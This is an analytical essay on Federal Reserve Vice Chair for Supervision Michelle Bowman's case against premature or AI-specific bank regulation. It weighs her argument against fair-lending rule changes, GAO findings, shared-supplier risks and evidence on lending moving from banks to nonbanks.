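# Michelle Bowman's case against premature or AI-specific financial regulation

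## Bowman's role and her earlier speeches on financial innovation

Michelle Bowman is the Vice Chair for Supervision of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and directs its oversight of banks. She argues that bank regulators should understand how banks use artificial intelligence, and apply the rules they already have, before they write new ones. "We need not rush to regulate," she said in November 2024, in a speech that Bloomberg covered in *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Shouldn't Rush to Contain AI* (2024). She warned that an overly conservative approach could push activity out of the regulated banking system or stop banks from using AI at all. She opposes premature rules and rules specific to AI, but her position leaves room for new rules later.

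### From a Kansas bank to the Fed's Board

Bowman, a lawyer, was vice president of Farmers & Drovers Bank, a small bank in Kansas, from 2010 to 2017. She was then the state's bank commissioner until November 2018, when she joined the Fed's Board of Governors. These dates come from *Michelle Bowman*, a short biography by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates financial authorities. Before 2010 she worked for a senator and two House committees, worked in emergency management and homeland security, and headed a consultancy in London. She is the first governor to serve in the role set aside for someone with community-banking experience, as she noted in *Opening Remarks* (2026).

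The supervision post came open in early 2025, when Michael Barr, who had proposed tougher capital requirements for banks, promised to give up the title. The Board had no vacancy, so President Trump had to pick a sitting governor or wait a year, American Banker explained in *Fed's Bowman wants 'open-minded' approach to innovation*. Bowman had opposed Barr's proposals. Trump chose her in March and the Senate confirmed her in June for a four-year term, which observers took as a sign of lighter regulation, according to The Sun's *Michelle Bowman sworn in as US Fed vice chair for supervision*. On July 29, 2025, she also began a renewable two-year term as chair of the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, Central Banking reported in *People*. The FSB's reports are not binding, but national authorities help write them and many follow them.

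### What bank regulators do, and what the Vice Chair can do alone

Regulation, in the strict sense, means binding rules that an agency makes under a statute. Supervision is the examination of individual banks by agency staff, who can demand that a bank fix the problems they find. Agencies also issue supervisory guidance, which is non-binding and describes what examiners regard as sound practice. In practice these overlap, because a bank whose examiner disapproves of a new product has good reason to drop it even if no rule forbids it. Bowman calls this the "soft" power of supervision, and much of her complaint about regulators concerns it rather than formal rules.

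Three federal agencies oversee US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Fed supervises state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, as well as the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. A large banking group therefore usually answers to more than one agency. The agencies' leaders also answer to Congress. The heads of the OCC and the FDIC were due to appear before a House committee in June 2026 alongside the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision and the credit unions' regulator, as Heltman noted in *Bank prudential regulators House testimony* (2026).

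Congress created Bowman's post, Vice Chair for Supervision, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis. The Vice Chair recommends policy on supervision and regulation to the Board and oversees the staff who carry it out. Bowman has the most influence over examinations. In February 2026 she described a review of every outstanding "Matter Requiring Attention", the formal finding that obliges a bank to act. Under the review, the Fed would downgrade findings that fell short of its standards to non-binding observations.

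She has much less freedom over rules. A Fed regulation needs a vote of the Board, where she has one vote of seven, and the Fed writes the main capital rules jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. She cannot bring a nonbank (a firm that lends, moves money or offers similar services without being a bank) under federal banking law; only Congress can make a general change to which firms that law covers. Her speeches carry a standing note that the views are her own and not necessarily her colleagues'. Still, holding off on rules is easier than adopting them, and a Fed rule on AI that the Vice Chair for Supervision did not want would probably struggle to reach a vote.

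### Three principles for blockchain

Bowman's current argument about AI took shape in earlier speeches about other financial innovations. In May 2024, while still an ordinary governor, she addressed a blockchain industry conference in Washington. Blockchain is the best-known kind of distributed ledger technology (DLT), in which many participants keep synchronized copies of a single record of transfers, with no central authority in charge. In that speech, *Innovation and the Evolving Financial Landscape* (2024), Bowman said that regulators often resist an innovation by reflex because it is new. She offered three principles that might help them get to "yes" more often: understand the innovation, be open to it, and make it a priority.

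Regulators need to understand not only the technology but also which firms are involved and what problem the product solves. This is hard with DLT because people want it for so many purposes. One bank may want to speed up cross-border payments, another may want to replace manual work between incompatible systems, and a manufacturer may want to tie payments to steps in its supply chain. Bowman asked whether tokenized products (digital tokens that represent a deposit or another asset) would duplicate existing deposits and payment systems and, if so, whether customers would keep the same legal protections.

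A month later, at a seminar in Salzburg, Bowman (2024) argued in *Innovation in the financial system* that regulators should first learn the technology and who supplies it, then define its use, and then consider the consequences, including those of wide adoption. Labels such as "AI", "tokenization" or "DLT" are of little help here. She wanted regulators to ask how the particular product works, what limits apply to it, and who controls it and is responsible for it. Innovators, she said, should drop the sales pitch they use on investors and admit what they do not know.

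The second principle, openness, applies mainly to regulators. Bowman argued that resisting change preserves what is familiar but may leave a banking system that is "safer and smaller" and also worse at serving the economy. In Salzburg she added that activity regulators refuse to allow may cross the regulatory perimeter, the line between firms under federal banking regulation and those under other, often lighter, regimes. The risk then remains in the financial system, where fewer people can see it. Her example was mortgage servicing, much of which moved from banks to nonbanks after 2008.

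Bowman wanted regulators to make innovation a priority, by which she meant doing more than tolerating it. She asked for clear and timely answers to banks' proposals and, in Salzburg, for regulatory "sandboxes", restricted settings in which firms can test a product. Her model was a 2019 joint statement by five federal agencies. It confirmed that a bank could, with a customer's consent, use data such as checking account activity to assess a borrower who might otherwise not qualify for a loan. She praised this statement even though it was new guidance about one specific practice, so she must object only to guidance that rules out uses before anyone has examined them.

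Bowman's speeches also set limits on innovation. She said that "no" is the right answer when an innovation solves no actual problem or when a bank cannot carry it out safely and lawfully. Some of the delay in cross-border payments is intentional, she said, because the checks that cause it deter crime, and a faster system that skips them is not a solution. In Salzburg she said that the ambitions of self-described "disruptors" proved the need for "a deliberate and cautious approach to regulation". She also held that the same activity with the same risk should face the same expectations, regardless of what it is called or who offers it.

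Bowman's principles include no test for how much a regulator must understand before acting. She asked whether agencies may use supervision and enforcement alone to govern an activity that regulations were not written to address, or whether Congress should step in, but she left the question open. Without such a test, much depends on what banks may do in the meantime, and the principle of openness favors letting them proceed.

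### The same case from a higher office

By February 2025 Bowman was the most likely candidate for the supervision job, and her tone had hardened. Speaking to Kansas bankers in *Bank Regulation in 2025 and Beyond* (2025), she called for a more "open-minded" approach to new technology. She said regulators may naturally put safety and soundness above every other aim, but that doing so would "ultimately stifle innovation" and threaten the long-term health of the banking system, as quoted by American Banker. She argued that regulators should understand a technology before adopting a "supervisory posture", and especially before examiners use their soft power to discourage it. She noted that as Kansas commissioner she had hosted an event on how banks could use blockchain. She also criticized a "more is better" approach to regulation and spoke of a perception, "and perhaps reality?", that regulators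 had been too hostile to innovation. Her examples included digital assets and AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bowman's Past Remarks Signal 'Tailored' Bank Supervision Priorities at the Fed*.

In August 2025, two months into her new job, Bowman told a blockchain symposium in Wyoming that banks and regulators should leave behind an "overly cautious mindset". She said in *Embracing Innovation* (2025) that they could either help shape a framework for the new technology or stand still and let it bypass the banks. She wanted the framework to give firms certainty, fit the risks of each actual use rather than an imagined worst case, respect general law on consumer protection and money laundering, and keep the United States the best place in the world to innovate.

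In Wyoming, Bowman said that existing guidance may in some cases be "inadequate and inappropriate" for emerging technology. This is in tension with her later advice on AI. In July 2026, in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, she said that firms should build on their existing risk-management frameworks. The two statements can be reconciled. When she spoke in Wyoming, Congress had just passed the GENIUS Act, which orders the agencies to write rules for stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), and the blockchain industry had complained of unclear standards and conflicting guidance. New rules would let banks take part. Her view of whether existing rules suffice therefore changes with the technology, but in both cases she wants banks to be able to use it under terms they can know in advance.

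In Madrid that November, Bowman said that rules from the years after the financial crisis "may or may not still be fit for purpose" and that they kept banks out of innovations they would like to join. Her two examples were AI and digital assets, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2025). She said banks would need to keep digital assets separate from their regular business on their balance sheets.

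### The end of the Novel Activities Supervision Program

These ideas also faced a practical test in her first months as Vice Chair. In August 2023, the Fed had set up its Novel Activities Supervision Program to examine banks' involvement with crypto-assets, significant DLT projects, and complex technology partnerships with nonbanks, as well as banks that concentrated on serving crypto and financial technology firms. The list did not include AI. The Fed notified the affected banks in writing. Specialists worked alongside each bank's usual examiners, and the level of scrutiny depended on how deeply a bank was involved. The program was also meant to build expertise, partly through contact with academics and industry. The Federal Reserve explained in *Creation of Novel Activities Supervision Program* (2023) that it created the program because existing supervisory approaches might not sufficiently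 address such activities.

On August 15, 2025, the Board announced that it would end the program, rescind the 2023 letter and return the work to ordinary supervision. In the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025), the Board explained that it had strengthened its understanding of the activities, their risks and how banks manage them, and would integrate that knowledge into the standard process. This fits Bowman's first principle, since a special unit studies a new activity and dissolves once the agency has learned enough. A sceptic could answer that the agency could also lose expertise by scattering specialists among general examiners. The two-paragraph announcement included no count of examinations, trained staff or problems found, so it cannot settle the matter. It does show that she prefers the normal supervisory process to oversight organized around a technology.

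In Wyoming, Bowman suggested that the Fed consider letting its staff hold very small ("de minimus") amounts of crypto or other digital assets, so that they could learn how owning and transferring them works. She said she would not trust a ski instructor who had never put on skis, however many books that person had read. She added that the limits on staff investments might make it harder to recruit and keep examiners with the right skills. She announced no change of policy. Those limits exist to stop examiners from having a stake in what they oversee, and even a tiny holding would leave a small conflict of interest.

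### From blockchain to AI

Bowman's position on AI came from her general view of how regulators should treat new technology, not from studying AI. Her May 2024 address, which contains the three principles, did not mention AI. In Salzburg she mentioned it briefly as one technology among several and used DLT as her example. Five months later she gave a whole speech on AI and repeated the second principle almost unchanged, saying "We must have an openness to the adoption of AI," as American Banker reported in *Fed's Bowman*.

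Bowman's advice to understand a new technology first may well hold for AI, as it does for ATMs, online banking and blockchain, but waiting has different effects with AI than it had with crypto, where she developed the advice. Banks looked to regulators for permission to enter crypto, and many stayed out while regulators hesitated, so delay meant lost innovation. AI often enters a bank through functions the bank already runs, such as fraud detection and customer service, and Bowman herself spoke in Wyoming of early benefits from banks' adoption of it. Banks are already using AI while regulators study it, so any harm from delay includes whatever goes wrong in the meantime.

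## Understanding AI first and relying on existing rules

Bowman gave her fullest account of AI on November 22, 2024, at a symposium in Washington on the US and Japanese financial systems. The argument that Bowman (2024) made in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A narrow definition of AI soon goes out of date, and a broad one invites regulators to treat very different things alike.
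2. The risk lies in what a bank uses AI for, not in the technology.
3. Existing law already covers most of the risks, through rules on fair lending, cybersecurity, data privacy, outside suppliers and quantitative models.
4. Regulators understand AI less well than the firms that build and use it.

Conclusion: regulators should build expertise, and check existing rules against actual risks, before they write new ones.

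Bowman called that check a gap analysis. She accepted that it might show a need for more regulation, and that regulators can be too permissive. She said poorly managed AI can harm customers, and pointed to generative AI (systems that produce text or other content), whose output is sometimes false or nonsensical.

### The trouble with defining AI

AI can be defined by its method, such as learning and reasoning, or by its results, such as doing tasks that would normally need a person. When the banking agencies asked for public comment on AI in 2021, they listed examples instead of choosing a definition, including voice recognition and algorithms that update themselves without human intervention. Bowman had "no strong feelings" about which definition is best, but she wanted to know what it would be used for. A definition in a rule determines who must comply. A detailed one would fail as soon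 as new kinds of AI appeared, while a broad one would last longer but cover uses with little in common.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, ran into the same difficulty. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some forms of regression analysis that have been around for decades could arguably count as AI. A rule for "AI" might therefore cover an ordinary credit scorecard.

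The European Union's AI Act is a counterexample. It defines AI broadly but attaches most of its duties to particular uses. It classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document the systems, manage their risks and check the quality of their training data, and lenders that use them must arrange human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

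A law can therefore define AI broadly and still treat its uses differently, so the problem of defining AI does not by itself rule out a law on it. Bowman would do better to reply that legislators who rank uses in a statute must guess which ones will matter, and will find the list hard to revise. The proposed delay gives this some support, since the Commission wanted more time partly because the technical standards that firms need were late. She could also ask why a lender should have duties for an AI model that it doesn't have for an older kind of model with the same effect on applicants.

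### Three uses of AI in one bank

Bowman's alternative is technology agnosticism, which means judging the risk of each use rather than the technology behind it. In 2024 she said the risk depends on the scope and consequences of the use, the underlying data, and the firm's ability to manage it. In a second speech called *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) asked more concretely whether a bank will use the AI for material tasks, how many employees can use it, and whether it directly affects customers.

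In 2024, Bowman discussed banks using AI to summarize documents, flag suspect checks and help decide loans, though she did not go through the rules for each use.

When an AI tool summarizes reports for staff, a person reads the summary before anyone acts on it. Bowman thought that such tools could save time without adding much risk. If the documents contain customer information, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts what the bank may disclose to outside firms and requires it to keep the data secure. If a supplier runs the tool, the agencies' guidance on third-party risk management also applies. Examiners could reasonably ask only what data the tool can access and whether staff check its output. But if a loan officer starts deciding applications from the summaries, an omission could lead the officer to deny someone a loan. Examiners should then treat the tool as part of the bank's lending,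 even though the software hasn't changed.

Flagging suspect checks affects customers more directly, because the bank may hold a deposit or freeze an account as a result. Federal rules limit how long banks can hold deposited funds, and the Consumer Financial Protection Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. GAO recounted that in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took action against a large bank whose automated fraud detection system unlawfully froze accounts. The bureau did not need an AI rule to do this. Bowman spoke mostly about the benefits of this use, but examiners should ask how often the system stops honest customers and how quickly a person corrects the mistake. They should also expect the bank to practice model risk management, which means testing and documenting models that may be wrong and limiting its reliance on them.

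Bowman said that using AI in loan decisions raises more substantial legal problems than other uses because it directly affects individual customers. A poor model can lose the bank money, a risk covered by the ordinary standards on safe and sound lending. It can also cause the bank to violate fair-lending law, which has changed considerably since her speech.

### What fair-lending law requires now

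The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also forbids them to discriminate against people because those people receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. The CFPB implements the Act through Regulation B.

A lender must tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would not understand its link to creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them.

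One method the CFPB accepts for identifying the reasons for a refusal is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. This is easy with a scorecard that adds up points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on many others, so the bank may struggle to tell which ones led to the refusal. The commentary contains no exemption for models that are hard to explain.

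The CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on how these duties apply to AI and other complex credit models. It withdrew the first on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second in the same batch. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the agency's explanation of how to do so with AI. A week later, GAO reported that some industry representatives wanted regulators to clarify this point.

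A larger change concerns unintentional discrimination. From 1977 until April 2026, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", which lawyers call disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group, unless the practice had a legitimate justification. The Fed added the test, relying on congressional committee reports, and the CFPB, which took over the regulation in 2011, removed it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that ECOA's text contains no language about effects, and that the test might push lenders to consider race or sex or deter them from innovative policies.

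The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change. Many opponents argued that the test matters especially for AI-driven credit models because intentional discrimination is hard to prove. The argument is strong because a model can combine harmless-looking facts into a stand-in for race or sex without anyone at the bank knowing. Applicants may then be able to show an unequal result but not intent, and Regulation B now states that ECOA does not recognize a claim based on effects alone.

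The new version took effect on July 21, 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and supporters of the change say this includes deliberately using a proxy for a protected characteristic. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, and some state laws do too. For credit cards and small-business loans, federal protection against unintended effects now depends on whether courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

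Two lawsuits could reverse the change. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), filed in Washington in May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the last briefs are due on January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other case on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

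These changes weaken Bowman's premise that existing law covers most AI risks. When she listed fair lending law in 2024 among the laws AI must comply with, Regulation B still included the effects test. She did not remove it, since the CFPB writes the regulation for banks and the Fed keeps a similar power only over certain car dealers. But other agencies can narrow the rules she relies on, and a regulator who defers new rules because existing ones suffice should reconsider when those rules are narrowed. Her defenders could answer that the change applies equally to lending decisions made without AI, so any remedy should apply to all lenders. That would be consistent with technology agnosticism, but they would be conceding that existing rules may leave a gap.

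### Risks that banks share

Technology agnosticism works less well for risks that no single bank can see. A hundred banks might each use AI for something minor and correctly judge that they could manage a day without it. But if they all depend on the same supplier, one failure there disrupts all of them at once. GAO warned of these single points of failure, and also of herding, in which firms that rely on similar models or data make similar decisions and amplify market swings. The evidence on herding is weaker, and some market participants expect firms' models and data to vary enough to prevent it.

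In October 2025 the FSB examined the supplier problem in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, using banks' reliance on a few providers of generative AI as its case study. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data and common definitions.

Bowman's 2024 speech offers only a partial answer. She said that grouping AI activities can reveal broad trends, such as the speed of adoption, but is an inefficient way to address concerns about individual banks' safety or financial stability. This seems wrong for shared suppliers, because the danger is visible only when someone adds up the uses of the same supplier. She also called for regulators at home and abroad to coordinate on financial stability, but didn't say what information they should collect or what actions they should take.

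A better defense of relying on existing rules is that dependence on a few suppliers is not peculiar to AI, since banks already depend on a few cloud providers. US banking agencies can examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. They could therefore supervise an AI company as an important supplier, without any rule about AI. But they would first have to ask every bank which AI systems it uses and for what, and they would need a working definition of AI to do so. Bowman's objections to definitions have much less force here, because an imperfect definition in a survey does little damage and the agencies can change it the following year.

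### How much existing law covers

Most of what GAO found in 2025 supports Bowman. Officials at the financial regulators told GAO that existing laws generally apply whether or not a firm uses AI, and most thought their legal powers were sufficient for now. Several industry groups and financial institutions broadly agreed. GAO also compared the banking agencies' guidance on model risk with a voluntary AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that the two generally matched.

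Agencies had also used these powers. Since fiscal year 2020 the OCC had issued 17 Matters Requiring Attention related to AI, and the CFPB had brought six enforcement actions. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) had written to a credit union about a program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income.

But GAO found two gaps, both at the NCUA. The agency's guidance on model risk, last updated in 2016, covered only interest-rate risk models, although credit unions were also using models for lending and fraud detection. Credit unions rarely have the resources to build AI themselves, but the NCUA had no power to examine the technology firms that serve them. Credit unions lie outside Bowman's authority, and neither gap is specific to AI, so she could say that GAO had done the kind of gap analysis she recommends and had found a need for better general tools.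 But such an analysis is of little use unless someone acts on it, and Congress had still not granted the missing power ten years after GAO first asked it to consider doing so in 2015.

GAO's findings on how banks apply the guidance are less favorable to Bowman's case. Between 2019 and 2023, the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks. It issued no formal demands for correction, and many of the banks managed their models satisfactorily. But some had classified AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent evaluation and looser controls. Those banks' risk assessments also did not explicitly capture complexities specific to AI. All seven banks provided only limited information on how they checked their AI models for bias. A technology-agnostic approach depends on ranking uses correctly by risk, and in practice banks do much of that ranking themselves.

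GAO's favorable assessment is also partly out of date. GAO completed its work before the CFPB dropped the effects test, and before the banking agencies in April 2026 excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) from their model risk guidance.

In December 2023 Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill specific to AI in finance. It would have tripled the penalties for certain securities violations committed with AI. That is hard to reconcile with technology agnosticism, because investors lose the same money whether or not the fraudster uses AI. But the bill would also have ordered the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal regulators, to look for gaps in existing rules, and given the NCUA more power over AI suppliers. Those parts are close to what Bowman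 and GAO recommend. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Learning first, and the cost of waiting

Few people dispute that regulators lag behind in understanding AI. Bowman pointed out that much of the work on AI happens outside banking, including testing generative models and gathering data to train them. She admitted that catching up would be hard because the agencies compete with private industry for a small pool of experts. GAO found that regulators had started training programs and working groups, but these do not guarantee that a bank's examiner can assess its credit model.

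However, regulators who do not understand AI will also apply existing rules badly, so their ignorance is a poor reason to prefer those rules. An examiner who cannot follow a lending model cannot tell whether the bank's stated reasons for refusing a loan are the true ones. Three private-sector organizations told GAO that inexperienced staff might also burden firms with unwarranted examinations or demands. Bowman can reply that an examiner's mistake affects one bank and is easier to correct than a bad regulation, and that examiners learn by examining. This is a fair case for starting with supervision, provided that examiners look closely enough to learn how banks use AI.

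Bowman's argument for understanding AI before regulating it is weaker as a reason for a long delay. In 2026 she said that Fed supervisors had been talking to banks about their use of AI for nearly a decade. By then the agencies had also had five years to consider the replies to their 2021 request for comment. She has set no deadline for reaching that understanding, and AI changes too quickly for anyone to understand it fully.

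Britain's financial regulators also rely mainly on existing, technology-neutral rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, criticized their "wait-and-see" approach and warned that it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Roughly three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee wanted the conduct regulator to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and which managers are responsible for the harm it causes. It also called for AI-focused stress tests and for the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under an existing regime for critical third parties.

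Regulators could do most of this under their existing rules and powers, without a new AI law, so the committee's criticism is compatible with Bowman's preference for existing rules. But the criticism is an argument against using that preference as a reason to do little. Some industry representatives told GAO that uncertainty about how regulations apply had made firms cautious about adopting AI, so clearer guidance might also serve her aim of encouraging innovation.

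Much therefore depends on the gap analysis, and Bowman left it vague. In 2024 she said it should identify gaps and "blind spots" and assess whether the current framework is fit for purpose. In 2026 she asked whether supervisory guidance is "fit for the future". She did not say in either speech who should carry out the analysis, when it should finish, or what finding would persuade her that a new rule was necessary. Fair lending would make a good first test. A regulator could run a bank's credit model on past applications, compare the results across groups, and check whether any federal rule still requires the bank to justify the differences.

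## Whether strict rules push activity out of banks and hold back innovation

Bowman's caution about new rules also rests on the harm a bad rule could do. In 2024 she warned that an overly conservative approach could drive activity out of the banks or stop them from using AI. These two claims need different evidence. If a rule discourages a bank from summarizing its own documents with AI, the bank works more slowly, but no activity moves to another firm. But if a rule delays the bank's AI-assisted loans, customers can go to an online lender that the rule doesn't cover.

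### The check-fraud figures

Bowman's main example of a benefit at risk is the fight against check fraud. She cited more than 15,000 reports between February and August 2023, covering $688 million in actual and attempted transactions. Those reports concern only check fraud connected with stolen mail. Financial institutions filed more than 680,000 reports of possible check fraud of all kinds in 2022, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Enhanced fraud detection process using machine learning recovers $375M*.

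Bowman cited the Treasury's announcement that tools including machine learning had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024 as evidence that AI could help. The previous year's total was $652.7 million (Government Executive, 2024). But machine learning accounts for only part of the $4 billion. The breakdown in CDO Magazine (2024) mentions it only for the $1 billion that the Treasury recovered from fraud involving its own checks, up from $375 million a year earlier. The rest came from identifying high-risk transactions ($2.5 billion), wider screening ($500 million) and changes to the payment schedule ($180 million).

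These figures show that AI can catch fraud on a large scale, but not that regulation has kept banks from using it. The Treasury was protecting its own payments, and no bank examiner supervises it. Bowman acknowledged that the nature of the fraud may differ, and said only that customers suffer if the regulatory environment is not receptive to such tools. To show that it is unreceptive, she would need examples, such as banks that gave up a fraud detection system because an examiner objected, and she offered none. She criticized regulators' response to check fraud as slow, uncoordinated and generally ineffective, which suggests too little action rather than too many rules.

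### Why banks have been slow with generative AI

Governor Michael Barr (2025), Bowman's predecessor as Vice Chair for Supervision, said in an April 2025 speech, *AI, Fintechs, and Banks*, that older forms of AI had already become essential in areas like fraud detection. Banks were moving more slowly with generative AI, he said, partly because they work in a highly regulated environment. He gave other reasons too. Generative AI sometimes produces false information and may answer the same question differently on different days, whereas banks need decisions they can explain and repeat. An AI agent that can read customer data and authorize payments would attract criminals. Many banks also keep their data in separate, aging systems that do not suit the technology.

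Barr did not estimate how much each obstacle matters, but several of them would remain even if regulators relaxed every rule.

Bowman has somewhat better evidence from bank examinations. In written testimony to a House committee in June 2026, Bowman (2026) said that many of the Fed's outstanding demands for correction had concerned procedures or documentation rather than threats to a bank's safety. She said this had diverted banks' attention from real financial risks and "inherently discouraged innovation". A bank busy correcting paperwork plausibly has less time for new projects, but she did not name any project that a bank had dropped.

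Bowman's phrase about preventing the use of AI "altogether" is too strong for the rules now in force. In July 2026, she said that banks were already using AI successfully and responsibly. She also said that each bank's management must decide when and how to innovate, so a bank without AI may have chosen to wait. Her warning about stricter rules could still be right, because adoption under today's rules cannot show how banks would respond to tougher ones.

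### Whether AI widens access to credit

Bowman made those remarks at the Fed's conference on financial inclusion. She also said there that AI, by drawing on more data, could help banks lend to people who have a poor credit history or none, but enough cash flow to repay a loan. She warned that prescriptive requirements risk limiting the innovation that can expand access. She repeated her 2024 caveat about legal compliance in credit decisions. She gave no figures on how many additional borrowers AI had reached.

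Online mortgage lending, an earlier case of lenders using new data and technology, gives little support to this hope. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found that online lenders seemed to use different information from other lenders to set interest rates. But online lenders served more creditworthy borrowers and did more refinancing than other nonbanks. They also charged a premium of 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points, apparently for convenience. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues concluded that the technology did not appear to "democratize credit access" or make credit cheaper.

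The study's data end in 2015, well before generative AI, and mortgages are only one kind of loan. In *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, Seru (2019), one of the study's four authors, described a more promising case. The online lender Kabbage judged small businesses on their sales, shipping costs and online reputation as well as their credit scores. He did not estimate how many of its borrowers a bank would have refused. A bank could test Bowman's claim directly by using AI to reassess applicants it had rejected, lending to some of them, and recording how many repaid.

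### How activity leaves the banks

Bowman's second claim is that strict rules push activity out of banks and hold back innovation. Suppose regulators required banks, but not other lenders, to pay for an outside audit of every AI model they use in small-business lending. By her reasoning, banks would raise their prices, take longer to decide or stop making the smallest loans. Some borrowers would then move to a state-licensed online lender, whose model no federal bank examiner would check. AI suppliers might also concentrate on selling to such lenders.

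But the online lender might still fund its loans with credit from a bank, move its payments through banks, and rent its AI from a supplier that banks also use. If its model misjudged borrowers and it could not repay the bank, the bank would bear the loss. A failure at the supplier would disrupt the lender and the banks at the same time. Banks would look safer only because the activity had left their books, which is what Bowman meant in 2024 when she said that too conservative an approach may offer only a "façade of safety".

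Her most detailed example is lending to companies. In *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, Bowman (2026) said banks' share of this lending fell from 48 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2025. She blamed rules that had become excessive relative to the risk, especially those on capital, the shareholder funding that absorbs a bank's losses. The capital rules treat a bank's loan to a private credit fund (which lends investors' money directly to companies) more favorably than its loan to a creditworthy company, so the bank has a reason to lend to the fund and let the fund lend to the company. Supervisors then find it hard to measure the risk, because banks report such loans under an industry code that also covers hedge funds, private equity funds and other vehicles. Bowman said the Fed would make the largest banks report on the finances of the nonbanks they lend to.

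She did not treat every such move as harmful. Banks' loans to private credit funds generally appeared well secured, she said, and defaults would have to be abnormally high to endanger the banks. She also said some riskier lending is better kept outside banks, because the funds can use money investors have agreed to lock up, while banks rely on deposits and short-term borrowing. So when a regulator learns that an activity has left the banks, it still has to find out who would bear the losses.

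### What happened to mortgages

Bowman (2026) told a Senate committee in February that nonbanks were gaining lending business without facing the same capital and liquidity standards as banks. In her June testimony, she gave the example of mortgages, of which banks made about 60 percent in 2008 and around 35 percent in 2023. Starting in 2008 makes the fall look larger. Bowman (2026) notes in a footnote to *Revitalizing Bank Mortgage Lending, One Step with Basel* that banks' share that year was "a bit high by historical standards" because some large nonbanks had just gone out of business.

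Banks' share of mortgage servicing also fell over the same period, from about 95 percent to 45 percent. Servicers collect payments and deal with borrowers in difficulty. Bowman noted that during the COVID-19 pandemic, borrowers were more likely to receive a pause in payments if a bank serviced their loan.

Buchak and colleagues tried to measure how much of the shift regulation had caused. They studied the years from 2007 to 2015, when the market share of "shadow banks", lenders that take no deposits, nearly doubled. Four things had made life harder for banks in that period:

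- higher capital requirements
- tougher capital treatment of mortgage servicing rights, the income a bank expects from servicing loans it has sold
- lawsuits over mortgages
- the closure of one federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose banks moved to the OCC

These changes affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there, so the study compared how lending changed in more and less affected areas. Better technology and a national recovery would have helped shadow banks in both, so a larger shift toward them in the more affected areas suggests that regulation played a role. For all four changes, banks cut lending more where they were under more pressure, and shadow banks replaced part of the lost lending.

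According to the slides on the earlier version, shadow banks gained an estimated 6.5 percentage points more market share in a county where banks had average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with no exposure. When the researchers also accounted for big banks' share of the local market, the estimate shrank by about two-thirds, which implies a gain of roughly 2.3 points. Big banks faced most of the lawsuits and may have been retreating for other reasons as well, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the lawsuits.

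To explain the national trend, Buchak and colleagues modeled how borrowers choose lenders and how lenders enter the market. They then estimated how market shares would have moved with and without the regulatory changes and the new technology. In the published version, regulation accounts for roughly 60 percent of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30 percent. A 2017 draft put the figures at up to 55 percent and 35 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including an index of regulatory burden that the researchers had to calibrate. The comparison between areas is firmer evidence that regulation mattered, but it does not by itself explain the whole national shift.

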